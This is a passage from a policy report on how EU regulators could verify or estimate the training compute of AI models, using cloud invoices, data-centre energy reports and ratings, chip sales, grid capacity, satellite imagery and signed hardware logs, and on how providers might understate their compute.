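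The bill also gives an upper limit on compute, since no chip can exceed its peak speed. For the 12.6 million chip-hours in the first example, the limit is 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. At the usual 20–60% utilisation, the likely range is 0.9 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A regulator therefore couldn't tell from the bill alone whether that model had passed the threshold. Data on traffic between the chips could narrow the range, and cloud companies already collect much of the information needed for such an estimate.

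The AI Office can't demand these records from the cloud company, but it can ask the provider for its invoices. Erben and colleagues also suggest that the provider voluntarily ask its cloud company to confirm the figures as proof of compliance. This seems the most practical option at present, because it needs no new law and a signed statement from another company is harder to fake than the provider's own spreadsheet. If a provider refused to ask for such a statement, the Office could reasonably examine its figures more closely.

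Such a statement is weaker evidence when the cloud company and the developer have close ties. Google and Meta own data centres, while OpenAI has had a partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. A developer could also split its work among several suppliers. If it divided the 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP run equally among three cloud companies, each would see only 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The Office should therefore ask for a complete list of suppliers before asking any of them for confirmation.

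### Data-centre reports and labels

The EU also collects energy figures directly from data centres. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364*, which implements part of the Energy Efficiency Directive, requires every data centre with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report by 15 May on the previous calendar year. The operator gives the site's location and owner, its total energy use, and the energy used by its computing equipment.

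The 500 kW cutoff is low enough to be useful. That much power can supply about 400 H100s, which would need about two years to perform 10^25 FLOP. Any single EU site that could train a model above the threshold in a few months should therefore be covered, unless it uses much more efficient chips.

The Commission can see each data centre's figures, but it must keep them confidential and publishes only totals for member states and the EU. The regulation doesn't say whether the AI Office may use the figures to check a model provider. An operator could well object, since it supplied the figures for a different purpose.

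Even with access to a site's annual energy report, the Office would learn only the maximum energy a training run there could have used. A site that reported 12 GWh for the year can't have hosted an 18 GWh run in that year, but one that reported 100 GWh could have hosted that run, five like it, or none. The reports also arrive late. A run that finished in January 2026 doesn't have to appear in one until May 2027, possibly long after the company released the model.

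On 21 September 2026 the European Commission published the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states then had two months to scrutinise it, according to Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme*. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes the July draft, which would give each data centre public grades from A to G for power usage effectiveness (PUE) and water use. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027.

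With these labels, anyone could check the PUE that a provider used in its calculation. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), a draft from March, defines class A as a PUE of up to 1.15 and class B as one between 1.15 and 1.25. A provider that assumed 1.1 for a class C site would need to explain the difference, although the label covers a whole year and a run in a cool month could have had a lower PUE. But PUE is one of the smaller uncertainties in the energy figure.

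The July draft would also move measurement of computing energy to the rack, where one customer's use is easier to separate from another's. But the label still describes the whole site, and operators supply the data themselves. According to Linklaters, the Commission will consider auditing in a review due by the end of 2028. It also plans to propose minimum performance standards for data centres in the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). Those standards could reduce the energy that training uses without making that energy easier to attribute to a model.

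### Chip purchases, grid connections, satellites and signed logs

A record of chip purchases can confirm that a company had enough hardware for a training run. This is most useful for small companies, since one that owns 500 H100s and rents no others would need about 19 months to perform 10^25 FLOP. For the largest companies, the record reveals almost nothing about a particular model. Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, which together could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 20 hours. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring chip sellers to disclose large sales, which would at least help regulators identify who owns big clusters.

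A grid connection limits how much electricity a site can draw. The run that averaged 8.6 MW couldn't have taken place at a site with a 5 MW connection unless it generated some of its own power. As with the annual reports, a larger connection proves only that the run was possible there.

Satellite images can reveal where a data centre is, roughly how big it is, and when its owner expanded it. They work best for very large sites such as xAI's in Memphis, which had 100,000 H100s in July 2024 and would have needed around 144 MW to run them all. They are of little help near the legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because a company can reach it in 90 days with about 3,250 H100s and less than 5 MW, which would fit inside an ordinary commercial data centre. Erben and colleagues would keep this kind of monitoring as a last resort for companies suspected of persistent fraud.

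Signed hardware logs would come closest to measuring compute directly. Each chip would record its own activity and sign the record with a built-in key, and inspectors would compare the logs with the provider's declaration. Erben and colleagues describe a proposal that combines on-chip logs with regular inspections and tracking of chip sales, because otherwise a company could do undeclared training on chips that nobody inspects. They say the technology isn't available yet and would need cooperation from governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers around the world.

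### Finding runs that nobody declared

When a provider declares a figure, the Office has something to check. To find an undeclared run, it has to notice that one is missing without knowing how many to expect. Erben and colleagues forecast the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, with estimates ranging from 25 to 2,007. They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, partly because the current one could catch more models than regulators can evaluate.

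For models on the EU market, the Office can start by running standard tests, which requires only black-box access. The scores give a rough idea of the compute used in training, because models trained with more compute tend to do better. If a model does far better than its declared compute would suggest, or if its provider has declared nothing, the Office can ask why. The scores are weak evidence, though, because better training data or distillation from a larger model can also raise them, and a company can train its model to do well on particular tests.

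A model that a company uses only internally is much harder to find, because outsiders can't test it. The Office would have to look for the hardware. It could keep a map of large clusters and their owners, and EU law could make cloud companies identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power. Erben and colleagues cite the 2023 US executive order on AI as a precedent. It required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

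That cutoff would be of little use in the EU. It corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, while 3,250 can pass the EU threshold in three months. An EU rule would need a cutoff about thirty times lower, which would cover many more data centres that have nothing to do with advanced AI. An employee who knows about the run might be a quicker source, since a large training run involves many people at the developer and often some at its cloud company.

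### Foreign sites and shared buildings

About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues. EU reporting rules don't apply there, and the new labels won't either. For a model trained in Texas or Inner Mongolia, the Office depends on what the provider hands over, what its suppliers agree to confirm, and any help the local government gives. Heim and colleagues warn that strict rules in one place could also push AI work to countries with less oversight.

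When a training run is spread over several sites, each site's records show only part of the run's energy use. If some of those sites are outside the EU, the Office may see a modest amount of electricity use at one EU data centre and be unable to tell that it belongs to a much larger run.

Shared buildings cause the opposite problem, because one total covers many jobs. Suppose a data centre used 50 GWh in a year, of which 18 GWh went to model A, 18 GWh to model B and the rest to other customers. If the same provider trained both models, it could report 10 GWh of model A's use under model B, and the site's total would still be correct. This could happen even in a data centre that the provider owns and doesn't share.

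The Office could make understatement harder by asking a provider to account for all the electricity it used at a site, instead of only the part it attributes to one model. A provider that understated that model's energy use would then have to assign the missing energy to some other job, with dates and chip-hours that fit. At a rented site, the provider's total would also have to match the operator's records.
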